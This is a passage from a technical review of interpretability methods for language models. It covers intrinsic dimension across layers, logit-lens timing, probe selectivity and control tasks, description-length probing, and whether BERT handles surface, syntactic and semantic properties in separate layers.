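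On another synthetic task, models had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" with a later year. In small Pythia models, intrinsic dimension (ID) rose and then fell across the layers. In larger ones, ID changed very little even as accuracy rose from the first layers.

If lower ID meant a better decision, more accurate models should have lower ID in their last layer. The table gives the rank correlation between accuracy and last-layer ID, first for the six Llama models and then for all models that scored above chance. A value of −1 would mean that the ranking by ID exactly reverses the ranking by accuracy.

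| Dataset | Six Llama models | All models above chance |
|---|---|---|
| COPA (causal reasoning) | −0.54 | −0.18 |
| COLD (causal reasoning) | −0.49 | −0.71 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | −0.77 | −0.80 |
| SST2 (film reviews) | −0.94 | −0.66 |
| AG News (news topics) | −0.77 | −0.12 |
| MMLU-STEM | −0.37 | −0.21 |
| MMLU humanities | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| MMLU social sciences | −0.14 | 0.05 |
| MMLU other subjects | −0.41 | −0.18 |

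Joshi and colleagues conclude that the correlation disappears in the wider group. It does for COPA, AG News and most of MMLU, but it remains strong for COLD and the two sets of film reviews. The type of task doesn't explain the split, because COPA and COLD both ask for the likelier cause or effect of an everyday event. With so few models, a handful of unusual ones could produce either result. The ID also means little by itself, since GPT-2 Small and Llama 3 8B Instruct both had a final-layer ID of 15.41 on COPA, but GPT-2 Small scored 48.9%, about chance, and Llama scored 84.8%.

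### When the answer first appears

The claim that intrinsic dimension (ID) peaks just before a decision depends on when the decision happens, and the logit lens can place the decision too late. The lens is in effect a linear probe that uses the output matrix's weights instead of weights trained on the layer. It can detect an answer only if the layer already encodes it in the directions that the output matrix uses.

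Suppose hidden states have three coordinates, and the output matrix takes the score for A from the first and the score for B from the second. A middle layer produces $(0.2,\,0.2,\,1)$ when A is right and $(0.2,\,0.2,\,-1)$ when B is right. The lens gives A and B equal scores on every question, while a trained probe could use the third coordinate to classify every question correctly. If a later block adds half of the third coordinate to the first and subtracts half from the second, the vectors become $(0.7,\,-0.3,\,1)$ and $(-0.3,\,0.7,\,-1)$. The lens now gets every question right, which suggests that the answer first appears in this later block, although the middle layer already contained the information.

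A linear probe could always have the same weights as the lens, so with enough training data it should be at least as accurate. The answer therefore becomes linearly decodable no later than the layer where lens accuracy rises, and possibly several layers earlier.

Wiegreffe and colleagues measured a delay of this kind in Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers. They ran the same question twice with the correct option under different letters, and copied the last token's hidden state from the first run into the second at a single layer. If the model then gave the first run's letter, the copied state already determined the answer. This happened at layer 24 for the colour questions, and the same layer had the main effect on HellaSwag, a harder test of choosing a plausible continuation. The lens showed its largest increases later, at layers 26 and 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the model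 needs a couple of layers to turn the encoded choice into a higher score for a letter.

The experiment did not compare the lens with a trained probe. The result shows that the information was present at layer 24 in a form the rest of the network could use, but not that a linear classifier could read it there. Still, an error of two to five layers matters for a claim that two events happen in neighbouring layers.

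The ID hump is clearest in MLP outputs, but if other decoders work like Olmo, MLP blocks do little to separate the answer options directly. In the same study, Wiegreffe and colleagues applied the lens to each block's output separately on HellaSwag. The MLP blocks raised the scores of all the answer letters together. Attention blocks at layers 26, 27 and 29 widened the gap between the predicted letter and the others, and a single attention head accounted for the effect at layer 24. An MLP block could still prepare information that attention uses later, which this test would miss.

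A model may also choose an option and its letter in separate steps. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, the lens on Olmo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, then switched abruptly to the right symbols at layer 29. Copying hidden states also promoted the new symbol decisively only from layer 29. The researchers propose that layer 24 encodes the chosen option's position in the list, and layer 29 encodes the symbol at that position.

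*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) presents evidence that models commit to an option before the prompt asks them to respond, then connect it to its letter closer to the output. By the end of the last option, a decoder has already processed the question and every possible answer, and only the cue to respond remains. Joshi and colleagues studied only the last token, which comes after that cue. If the model has already chosen by then, the changes in ID at the last token may reflect how it retrieves the letter rather than how it decides.

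### Learning from examples and from fine-tuning

A model can improve at multiple-choice questions through few-shot prompting, which adds solved examples to the prompt without changing the weights, or through fine-tuning, which changes them. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods at similar accuracy. They examined the last token's hidden states in six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, using 9,181 MMLU questions from 57 subjects.

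In Llama 3 8B, intrinsic dimension (ID) rose from 2.5 after the first attention block to a peak around layer 16 of 32, then dropped sharply over the next three layers. The peak was 14 with no examples, 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning. After the drop, ID kept falling gradually towards the output with examples, but rose again without them. This agrees with Joshi and colleagues' finding that examples lower ID in the last layer, and also shows that examples raise ID in the middle layers.

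The two studies agree less about where the peak is. Doimo and colleagues found a clear peak in the residual stream, which they measured after the normalisation step at the start of each block. Joshi and colleagues found that the residual stream changes gradually and the peak is in the MLP outputs. The studies differ in both normalisation and choice of questions, and either could explain the disagreement.

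ID gives one number per layer, so Doimo and colleagues also looked for clusters. They estimated the density of points around each hidden state, treated density peaks as cluster centres, and merged any two clusters whose separation could be due to chance. They then used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the clusters matched a set of labels, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 a perfect match.

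Before the ID peak, few-shot prompts formed clusters by subject. The index for Llama 3 8B rose from below 0.27 without examples to 0.82 with five, and 75 of the 77 clusters in layer 4 consisted mostly of questions from one subject. Related subjects, such as chemistry and physics, had neighbouring clusters. The prompts themselves may explain part of this clustering. The benchmark supplies only five examples per subject, so questions from the same subject came with the same five examples, and this shared text could group them in an early layer regardless of how well the model understood the subject.

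After the peak, fine-tuned models formed a few large clusters, most dominated by one answer letter. The index for answers rose sharply in the middle of the network to about 0.25 in Llama 3 8B and 0.2 in Mistral 7B. With few-shot prompting, it stayed below 0.05 in both models, although accuracy was about the same as after fine-tuning. The late layers were similar under the two methods only in Llama 3 70B, where the index was about 0.45 after fine-tuning and 0.35 to 0.40 with few-shot prompting.

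The small models thus reached the same accuracy with very different geometry. Doimo and colleagues explain that a model answers correctly if each point lies on the right side of a boundary, however close, while separate clusters form only when confidence moves the points well away from it. Clustering by answer therefore indicates confidence more than correctness.

Llama 2 7B, the least accurate of the six models, had no ID peak, but it still went through the same change from many clusters to few in the middle of the network. The peak is therefore an unreliable marker of this reorganisation.

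### Paths through the layers

Cluster counts and ID compare whole clouds of points, one layer at a time. Another approach follows a single prompt from layer to layer and treats its vectors $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_L$ as points along a path. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, define several measures for such paths. The path length is the total distance covered:

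$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \lVert h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell\rVert.$$

Curvature is the angle by which the path turns at each layer. If $v_\ell = h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$ is the step into layer $\ell$, then

$$\kappa_\ell = \arccos\!\left(\frac{v_\ell\cdot v_{\ell+1}}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert\,\lVert v_{\ell+1}\rVert}\right).$$

A path from $(0,0)$ to $(3,0)$ then to $(3,4)$ has length 7 and turns once by a right angle, or 1.57 radians. The third measure, the convergence index, is the mean distance from prompts in a category to prompts outside it, minus the mean distance between prompts in the category. It is positive when prompts in the category are closer on average to each other than to other prompts.

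Pandey and colleagues applied these measures to 150 short prompts in three models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They report a mean curvature of 0.71 to 0.83 radians for reasoning prompts and 0.27 to 0.31 for small variations in wording. They suggest that curvature could be used to estimate a task's difficulty without labels. Prompts from the same category, such as animals, converged in the middle and late layers. An index of this convergence peaked between 0.41 and 0.58, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for random categories.

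The team used the last token for single-word concepts and the mean over all tokens for longer prompts, so some differences between prompt types may come from the readout. A caption for the results on ambiguous words gives a ratio of 6.5 "in mock data", while the text reports 5.6 for GPT-2, so it is unclear how much of the plotted data came from real models. The definitions are useful, but the link between curvature and difficulty needs an independent test.

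*The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) gives better evidence that paths converge on an answer. It followed hidden states through four models as they answered short factual questions. For the first half to two thirds of the network, the state held only a weak trace of the answer, and moving it almost never corrected the model's reply. The answer then appeared at a single layer. From that layer on, the states for all questions with the same answer lay near one central point, regardless of the question, and moving a state to another answer's central point changed the reply. Wrong answers formed in the same way, and in near misses the right answer ranked second at the layer where the wrong one first appeared.

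This account is more specific than a fall in intrinsic dimension (ID), because it identifies which points come together and what they have in common. But it requires the researcher to know the answers, whereas ID can be measured without labels. The experiments did not cover larger models or open-ended answers, which have no fixed set of central points.

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so their representations change from token to token as well as from layer to layer. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, studied this mainly in Qwen3. They collected the last hidden state at every step while the model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and estimated the ID of these states at each layer. ID fell in the middle layers, where Cheng and colleagues and Doimo and colleagues had found a peak.

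The choice of points is a likely reason. Both earlier studies took one vector from each text, whereas Zhang and colleagues took many from each solution. Successive steps of a solution depend on each other, as do the tokens of a prompt in Viswanathan and colleagues' study. The estimator is a less likely cause, because Joshi and colleagues tried one with the same averaging and still saw a hump, though in MLP outputs.

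Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe to recognise abstract patterns, such as the ABBA pattern in "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained it on one vocabulary and tested it on the other, using what each layer added to the residual stream. The probe did best in the middle layers, at a similar depth to the fall in ID, while another probe, which identified the visible word, did worse there. In Cheng and colleagues' study, probes for grammar and meaning reached their full accuracy in middle layers where ID was high. Probes for abstract properties can therefore do well where ID is high or low.

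## What a probe's accuracy says about a layer

Tenney and colleagues' order of tasks in BERT and Cheng and colleagues' link between the ID peak and grammar both rest on the accuracy of trained probes. But a probe learns from labelled examples, so it can supply information that the layer lacks. If a layer encodes only which word is at each position, a probe can still learn from its training data that "river" is a noun and "of" a preposition, and tag both correctly. Researchers broadly accept that probes do some of this, but they disagree about whether it is a fault and what to measure instead.

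### Random labels for every word

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "river" might be an adverb in every sentence. They then trained the same kind of probe on the same hidden states to predict these tags. Because the tags are random, the probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. This also works on new sentences, because each word keeps its tag, whereas memorising the fully shuffled labels that Cheng and colleagues used as a check would not help with new sentences.

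Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives both scores, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

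The large non-linear probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on random ones, so it uses nearly all of its extra capacity to memorise. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowers its accuracy on real tags, so probes with hundreds of units are much larger than tagging requires. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not make the non-linear tagging probes more selective.

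Choosing a probe is harder for syntax. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to pick out each word's head in the parse tree, with a control task that arbitrarily attaches every occurrence of a given word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on real heads and 82.4% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer found more of the real heads, 92.3%, but scored even higher on the control, 93.0%. Hewitt and Liang conclude that ELMo holds some information about trees that a bilinear probe misses, and that a researcher might reasonably accept a less selective probe to extract it.

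The order of ELMo's two layers also reverses when they are ranked by selectivity instead of accuracy. The linear tagging probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which is closer to the embeddings, and that the probe uses a word's identity as a shortcut to its tag.

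The second layer is 0.6 points less accurate than the first on real tags and 6.0 points less accurate on random ones, so it leads by 5.4 points in selectivity only because words are harder to memorise from it. This is good evidence that word identity may explain the first layer's small lead in accuracy, but it doesn't show that the second layer represents parts of speech better, and Hewitt and Liang leave that question open. There was no reversal with the bilinear probe for heads, where the first layer led in both accuracy and selectivity (6.7 against 6.2).

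### What the network contributes to the control score

If control accuracy measured only the probe, it should not depend much on the network being probed. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2 with a linear probe, a non-linear probe and their own method. Their method trains only a prefix of 200 vectors placed before the input, and GPT-2 itself outputs a symbol for the tag. The table gives accuracy in percent.

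| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random weights | Random tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Non-linear probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

Control accuracy dropped for every method when Li and colleagues replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones. The two usual safeguards led to opposite conclusions about prompting. On the trained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8, which suggests that it mostly memorises. On the random network, it barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns almost nothing by itself. Li and colleagues favour the second interpretation but say they cannot yet explain the result. A prefix can act only through GPT-2's layers, so random weights may simply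 prevent it from learning anything.

GPT-2 cannot contain the random tags, because the researchers drew them after its training, but it can represent a word's identity in a form that makes the word's tag easy to learn. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe's capacity and how clearly the layer identifies words. That clarity is the same for two external probes reading the same layer, but it may differ when one probe reads two layers, as it seems to in ELMo. Selectivity is thus a better guide for choosing a probe than for ranking layers.

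### Why a later layer cannot hold more about the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that researchers should hold probes back. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property $T$ and a representation $R$, which is the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$:

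$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. The true $H(T\mid R)$ is unknown, but the average surprise of any probe $q$ at the right answers, its cross-entropy $H_q(T\mid R)$, can never be lower. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T\mid R).$$

A better probe gives a bound closer to the true value. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can, whatever its size, and there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding it. Pimentel and colleagues also object to selectivity. The ideal solver of a control task is a lookup table that stores each training word with its label, so choosing probes for selectivity favours those that memorise poorly. They see no reason to penalise memorising, since people also learn a language partly by memorising its words.

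Their definition has an awkward consequence. Suppose that no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors in BERT, which is very plausible for lists of hundreds of real numbers. Then one could in principle work back from the vectors to the sentence $S$, and

$$I(T;S) = I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)).$$

Alain and Bengio used the data processing inequality to argue that later layers cannot gain information about the input. If this assumption holds at every layer, they don't lose any either, so each layer contains as much information as the plain text. A perfect probe would then reveal facts about English but none about BERT.

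The equation, like Alain and Bengio's argument, applies to all of a layer's vectors together, so attention can still add information to a single token's vector. This only partly supports the idea that a token gains information with depth. Pimentel and colleagues point out that, in exact arithmetic, even one contextual vector would differ for every sentence and so identify the whole sentence. If that were already true after the first layer, the vector at "bank" would contain all the information in the sentence, and later layers could add none.

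No real probe could recover a sentence from the distant decimal places of one vector. When accuracy keeps rising over many layers, it therefore measures how easily a probe of limited size, trained on limited data, can extract the property. Asking where information is in a network has to mean asking where it is easy to extract.

Pimentel and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. They probed multilingual BERT in eleven languages and compared it with fastText, a set of static word vectors. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. FastText reduced it to 0.39 bits and BERT to 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. On part of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. On the type of grammatical link between two words, it did better in all eleven, but by 12% at most.

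In the other six languages, the estimated gain for parts of speech was negative, as low as −0.13 bits in Turkish. A true gain can't be negative, because BERT's vector determines the word and therefore its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to finite training data. Although they trained 50 probes for every estimate and kept the best, the scores still depended on how hard the information was to extract. They call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction but don't propose one.

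### Minimum description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe can extract labels from hidden states by the length of a message. Alice has the hidden states and their labels, and she must send the labels to Bob, who has only the hidden states, in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so better predictions shorten the message. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the message length must also account for getting one to him.

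In the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends some labels without any prediction, both train identical probes on them, and she uses the predictions to send the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far. With $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at positions $t_1,\dots,t_S$, the total length is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

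where $\theta_i$ are the weights of the probe after training on the first $t_i$ examples.

Suppose Alice has to send 16 tags of four possible kinds. Without predictions, each tag takes 2 bits, or 32 in all. The table shows the probability that a probe on each of two layers assigns to the correct tags, and how many bits each block then takes.

| Tags sent | Layer A: probability | Layer A: bits | Layer B: probability | Layer B: bits |
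|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 3–4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 5–8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 9–16 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Total | | 8.5 | | 13.2 |

Both probes end up equally accurate, so testing them only after training would show no difference between the layers. The code is shorter for layer A because its probe needed fewer examples to reach that accuracy.

In a second method, the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights and then the labels. Weights that must be precise take more bits, so training removes units the probe doesn't need. The online code penalises the amount of data and the variational code penalises the size of the probe, but they gave similar results on ELMo. The next table shows Voita and Titov's scores for a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, with online code lengths in thousands of bits.

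| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the embeddings, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones. This is expected, because an embedding identifies the word exactly, while the real tag of a word like "love" depends on the sentence. The code length still separates the tasks, at 302,000 bits for random tags and 173,000 for real ones. On layer 1, the variational probe kept 55 and 35 units in its hidden layers for real tags, but 272 and 260 for random ones. The large probe that Hewitt and Liang's test had marked as unselective can therefore produce a sensible result if the measure includes the probe's size.

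Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Changing the random seed reversed the order of ELMo's layers by accuracy, with one seed giving 97.48 and 97.31 and another giving 97.38 and 97.48, while the gap between their code lengths stayed large. But in Voita and Titov's further tests with edge-probing tasks, the variational and online codes sometimes disagreed on which layer had the shorter code, so small differences between layers remain hard to interpret. For entities, the variational code was shorter on layer 1 (27,000 bits, against 30,000 on layer 2), while the online code was shorter on layer 2 (26,000 bits, against 27,000 on layer 1).

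Part-of-speech tags have a shorter code on layer 1 than on layer 2, which agrees with accuracy but not with selectivity. The code could still be shorter because words are easier to identify in layer 1. Comparing each code with its control favours layer 2, as selectivity does, because random tags need a code 5.4 times as long as real tags on layer 1 and 6.2 times as long on layer 2.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) supplies some of the theory that Pimentel and colleagues had asked for. It replaces ordinary mutual information with a Bayesian version that allows for finite data and an imperfect probe. The Bayesian version does not obey the data processing inequality, so a later layer can score higher than the input it was computed from.

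### Information beyond the word itself

Another way to deal with word identity is to give it to the probe as an input. Researchers often instead train one probe on a layer and another on a baseline, such as the word embeddings, and subtract the scores, but this can hide what the layer adds. For example, if a label consists of two independent bits, and the embedding encodes only the first while the layer encodes only the second, each probe gains one bit and the difference is zero, even though the layer holds information the embedding lacks.

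*Conditional probing* (2021) avoids this by giving the baseline $B$ to both probes. One probe receives the baseline with a vector of zeros, the other the baseline with the layer's hidden state $h_\ell$. If $H_V$ is the lowest cross-entropy that a chosen family $V$ of probes can reach, the layer's new usable information is

$$I_V(h_\ell \to T \mid B) = H_V(T\mid B) - H_V(T\mid B, h_\ell).$$

In the example, this gives the correct answer of one bit. The method doesn't count information the layer repeats from the baseline, or penalize the layer for making the word hard to identify. For perfect probes, the two calculations would agree whenever the hidden state determines the baseline, as Pimentel and colleagues proved for their own measure of gain. They can differ for real probes, which may fail to recover the word from a deep layer. Applied to ELMo, the method would therefore distinguish better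 tag information from easier word identification, which neither selectivity nor code length does.

### Control labels for positions

A probe can exploit position as well as words, which was the risk in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026). Mehrafarin and Konstas took hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B as the models wrote out their reasoning on 25 tasks. They labelled each state by whether copying it into a run that had to answer immediately produced the right answer. Linear probes predicted this label from the state alone with an average AUROC of 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

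Earlier states produce the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by estimating a state's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this. The origin control gives all states at the same position one fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising positions. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate but nothing else about a state predicts its label.

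| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Position alone thus explains little of the score. All 50 probes beat the within-position control, although the one for Qwen on Causal Judgement, a set of questions about what caused an event, did so by only 0.042 and fell slightly below the origin control. The probes also carried over to tasks they had not trained on, averaging 0.663 for Llama, compared with 0.518 for the within-position control probes. This is hard to explain by memorising examples. The controls don't rule out other shortcuts, including the one that Hewitt and Liang worried about. If states at numbers or at certain words tend to produce the right answer, a probe could rely partly on recognising those words. A control task can only address a known confound,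 and Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted theirs to the one they knew about.

### How large should a probe be?

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues recommend using the least expressive probe unless there is a reason to use a larger one. They also recommend reporting control tasks and repeating the experiment with different seeds and data splits. They urge caution when a non-linear probe succeeds and a linear one fails, because the non-linear probe may be computing the property from other features. Mehrafarin and Konstas likewise chose linear probes because these are simple enough to read what a state encodes without learning the task themselves.

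Using simple probes is now common advice, but the argument for it is incomplete. Simple probes make sense if the aim is to find information that later layers can readily use, an advantage that Pimentel and colleagues also acknowledge. But later layers also perform nonlinear operations. The MLP block in the smaller BERT has 3,072 hidden units, three times as many as the large probe in Hewitt and Liang's table, so the network may easily use information that a linear probe cannot extract. A linear probe can also memorise, as its 71.2% accuracy on random tags shows. Description length penalises complexity instead of setting a fixed limit on it, but the penalty still depends on the kind of probe, the training method and the number of labelled examples.

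The choice between a linear and a non-linear probe matters least for properties like part of speech, where the linear probe comes within 0.1 points of the non-linear one. It matters more for ELMo's parse trees, where the non-linear probe found 3.3% more of the heads. Researchers disagree about whether ELMo encodes those extra heads or the probe computed them, because they define encoding differently.

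## Whether each kind of task has its own layers

A probe's accuracy may measure only how easily it can extract a property, but the easiest layer may still differ between kinds of property. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, concluded that BERT has surface information in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. The order that Tenney and colleagues found, from parts of speech to coreference, is consistent with this. Niu and colleagues re-analysed both sets of results in 2022 and found clear support only for the surface tasks.

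### Ten tasks in BERT's twelve layers

Jawahar and colleagues trained probes on the classification token of the smaller BERT, using ten tasks that each test one property of a sentence. The table gives accuracy in percent and the level the team assigned to each task.

| Task | Level | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
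| Word content | surface | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 |
| Depth of the parse tree | syntactic | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 |
| Top-level constituents | syntactic | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
| Bigram shift | syntactic | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
| Tense | semantic | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 |
| Singular or plural subject | semantic | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
| Singular or plural object | semantic | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 |
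| Odd man out | semantic | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |
| Coordination inversion | semantic | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |

The sentence-length results give the clearest support for a surface level. In trained BERT, accuracy drops by almost 27 points between layers 3 and 12, whereas a BERT with random weights still scores 90.9% at layer 12. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that training stores more complex features at the expense of simple ones. The low score for word content at layer 1 is probably due to reading from the classification token, which has had only one round of attention to gather information about the words. Each word's own vector should still identify it.

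Niu and colleagues tested the three levels with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of tasks. If $C$ pairs have the same order by level and by best layer, and $D$ pairs have opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(n-n_1)(n-n_2)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, $n_1$ the number that share a level and $n_2$ the number that share a best layer. Ten tasks make 45 pairs, of which 24 agree, 3 disagree, 14 share a level and 5 share a best layer. The correlation is therefore $21/\sqrt{31 \times 40}$, or 0.596.

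Most of the agreement comes from the two surface tasks, which peak in lower layers than all the others. Without them, 8 pairs agree and 3 disagree, and the correlation drops to 0.269, which could easily arise by chance with eight tasks. Niu and colleagues also tried giving every task a different layer, choosing the assignment with the highest combined accuracy. That gave a correlation of 0.455 for all ten tasks and 0.049 without the surface tasks.

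These figures depend on how the tasks are labelled, however. Niu and colleagues agree with one of their reviewers that tense and number are arguably matters of grammar rather than meaning. If the three tense and number tasks count as syntactic, ten pairs of syntactic and semantic tasks fit the pipeline and none contradict it, which raises the correlation from 0.269 to 0.60. But only two semantic tasks then remain, so the original ten tasks can neither establish a semantic level nor rule one out. Some peaks are also nearly flat. Accuracy on tense varies by only 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11, so its best layer is almost arbitrary.

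Another of Jawahar and colleagues' results fits the three levels badly, because phrase type is a syntactic property but by one measure is clearest at the bottom of the network. They grouped 3,000 phrases of known type, such as noun phrases and verb phrases, by their vectors, without training a probe. The groups matched the phrase types best at layer 1, scoring 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score fell to 0.19 by layer 12.

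### What a correlation of 0.933 shows

Niu and colleagues correlated two measures of depth with the pipeline order of Tenney and colleagues' eight tasks. The centre of gravity, which averages the layers weighted by the probe's mixing weights, correlated weakly ($r=0.319$, $p=0.44$). The expected layer, which weights each layer by how much it improves the score, correlated very strongly ($r=0.933$, $p=0.0005$).

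Niu and colleagues still reject the second figure as evidence for a pipeline. They argue that averaging layer numbers is a statistical fallacy because the numbers are ordinal, giving an order but not a distance. They also point out that the most semantic tasks gain from layers throughout the network, so an average layer does not locate them.

The objection that layer numbers are only ordinal is weak. A layer number counts how many layers have processed a vector, so an average of layer numbers is a meaningful amount of processing, even if some layers do more than others. The correlation also holds for a purely ordinal measure. Using Tenney and colleagues' charts, Niu and colleagues ranked each task's layers by the gain they brought and correlated that ranking with depth. A value of 1 would mean that each layer brought a smaller gain than the one before. Parts of speech scored 0.659 and relations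 0.261, and across the eight tasks these values correlate with the pipeline order at −0.793 ($p=0.02$). This trend depends heavily on the tasks at the two ends, parts of speech and relations, and the correlation is only −0.44 without them.

The objection about spread is much stronger. Suppose one task gains equally from each of BERT-large's 24 layers, which gives it an expected layer of 12.5. Another task makes 80% of its gains at layer 1 and the rest evenly over layers 2 to 24, so its expected layer is

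$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 13 = 3.4.$$

The two tasks' expected layers are nine apart, yet both tasks keep improving up to the top of the network. In Tenney and colleagues' data, how concentrated a task's gains are correlates with the pipeline order almost as strongly as the expected layer does ($r=-0.869$, $p=0.005$). The largest single gain comes at layer 1 for six of the eight tasks and within the first four layers for the other two.

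Niu and colleagues conclude that the data are equally consistent with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all layers, with semantic information spread more evenly. The figure of 0.933 shows that probes need more layers, on average, for tasks later in the pipeline, but not that BERT finishes one kind of analysis before it starts the next.

### Distance between words

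A pronoun may be many words away from what it refers to, while a part of speech belongs to a single word. The order of tasks across layers could therefore reflect distance rather than linguistic level. Jawahar and colleagues' data on subject-verb agreement show an effect of distance within one task. They hid the verb and trained a probe to predict whether it was singular or plural. With no nouns of the opposite number between subject and verb, accuracy started at 90.9% and peaked at 95.7% at layer 8. With four such nouns, it started at 20%, far below chance because the nouns led to wrong predictions, and peaked at 48.9% at layer 9.

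Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, examined this problem in the smaller BERT, using all of Tenney and colleagues' tasks except parts of speech. They defined context length as the distance between the first and last words of the spans the probe must label. The expected layer rose with context length for dependencies, semantic roles, coreference and relations.

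If one task's examples are longer than another's, the order of their average layers can reverse. Suppose that dependencies have an expected layer of 3 in short contexts and 6 in long ones, and entities have 4 and 7. Dependencies come first at either length, but if 90% of the dependencies are long and 90% of the entities are short, the averages are 5.7 for dependencies and 4.3 for entities. Slobodkin and colleagues found this kind of reversal in BERT. Dependencies had the lower expected layer in every range of lengths, but they had the higher one when dependencies spanning nine words or more were compared with entities spanning three to five. Short names may therefore be one reason why Tenney and colleagues found a low expected layer for entities.

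To compare tasks $t_1$ and $t_2$ fairly, Slobodkin and colleagues give both the same mix of lengths $c$:

$$\sum_c \Big(\bar E_\Delta[\ell \mid c, t_2] - \bar E_\Delta[\ell \mid c, t_1]\Big)\, P(c \mid t_1).$$

In the example, this gives a difference of one layer regardless of the mix. In BERT, the correction shrank the gap between one pair of tasks by 86%, made the gap between another pair more than 50 times larger, and reversed the order of the tasks in some pairs.

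The team could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by varying the context lengths. This figure exaggerates the problem, because it lets each task have its own mix of lengths, even an unrealistic one. It is also a small share of the 5,040 possible rankings, so BERT still constrains the order considerably. The measure of length is crude for entities, because it counts only the words in the name. "Toronto" has a context length of one word, although only the words around it show that it is a baseball team. Controlling for context length therefore removes one confound but does not equalise how much of the sentence each task requires.

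### Different layers for different sentences

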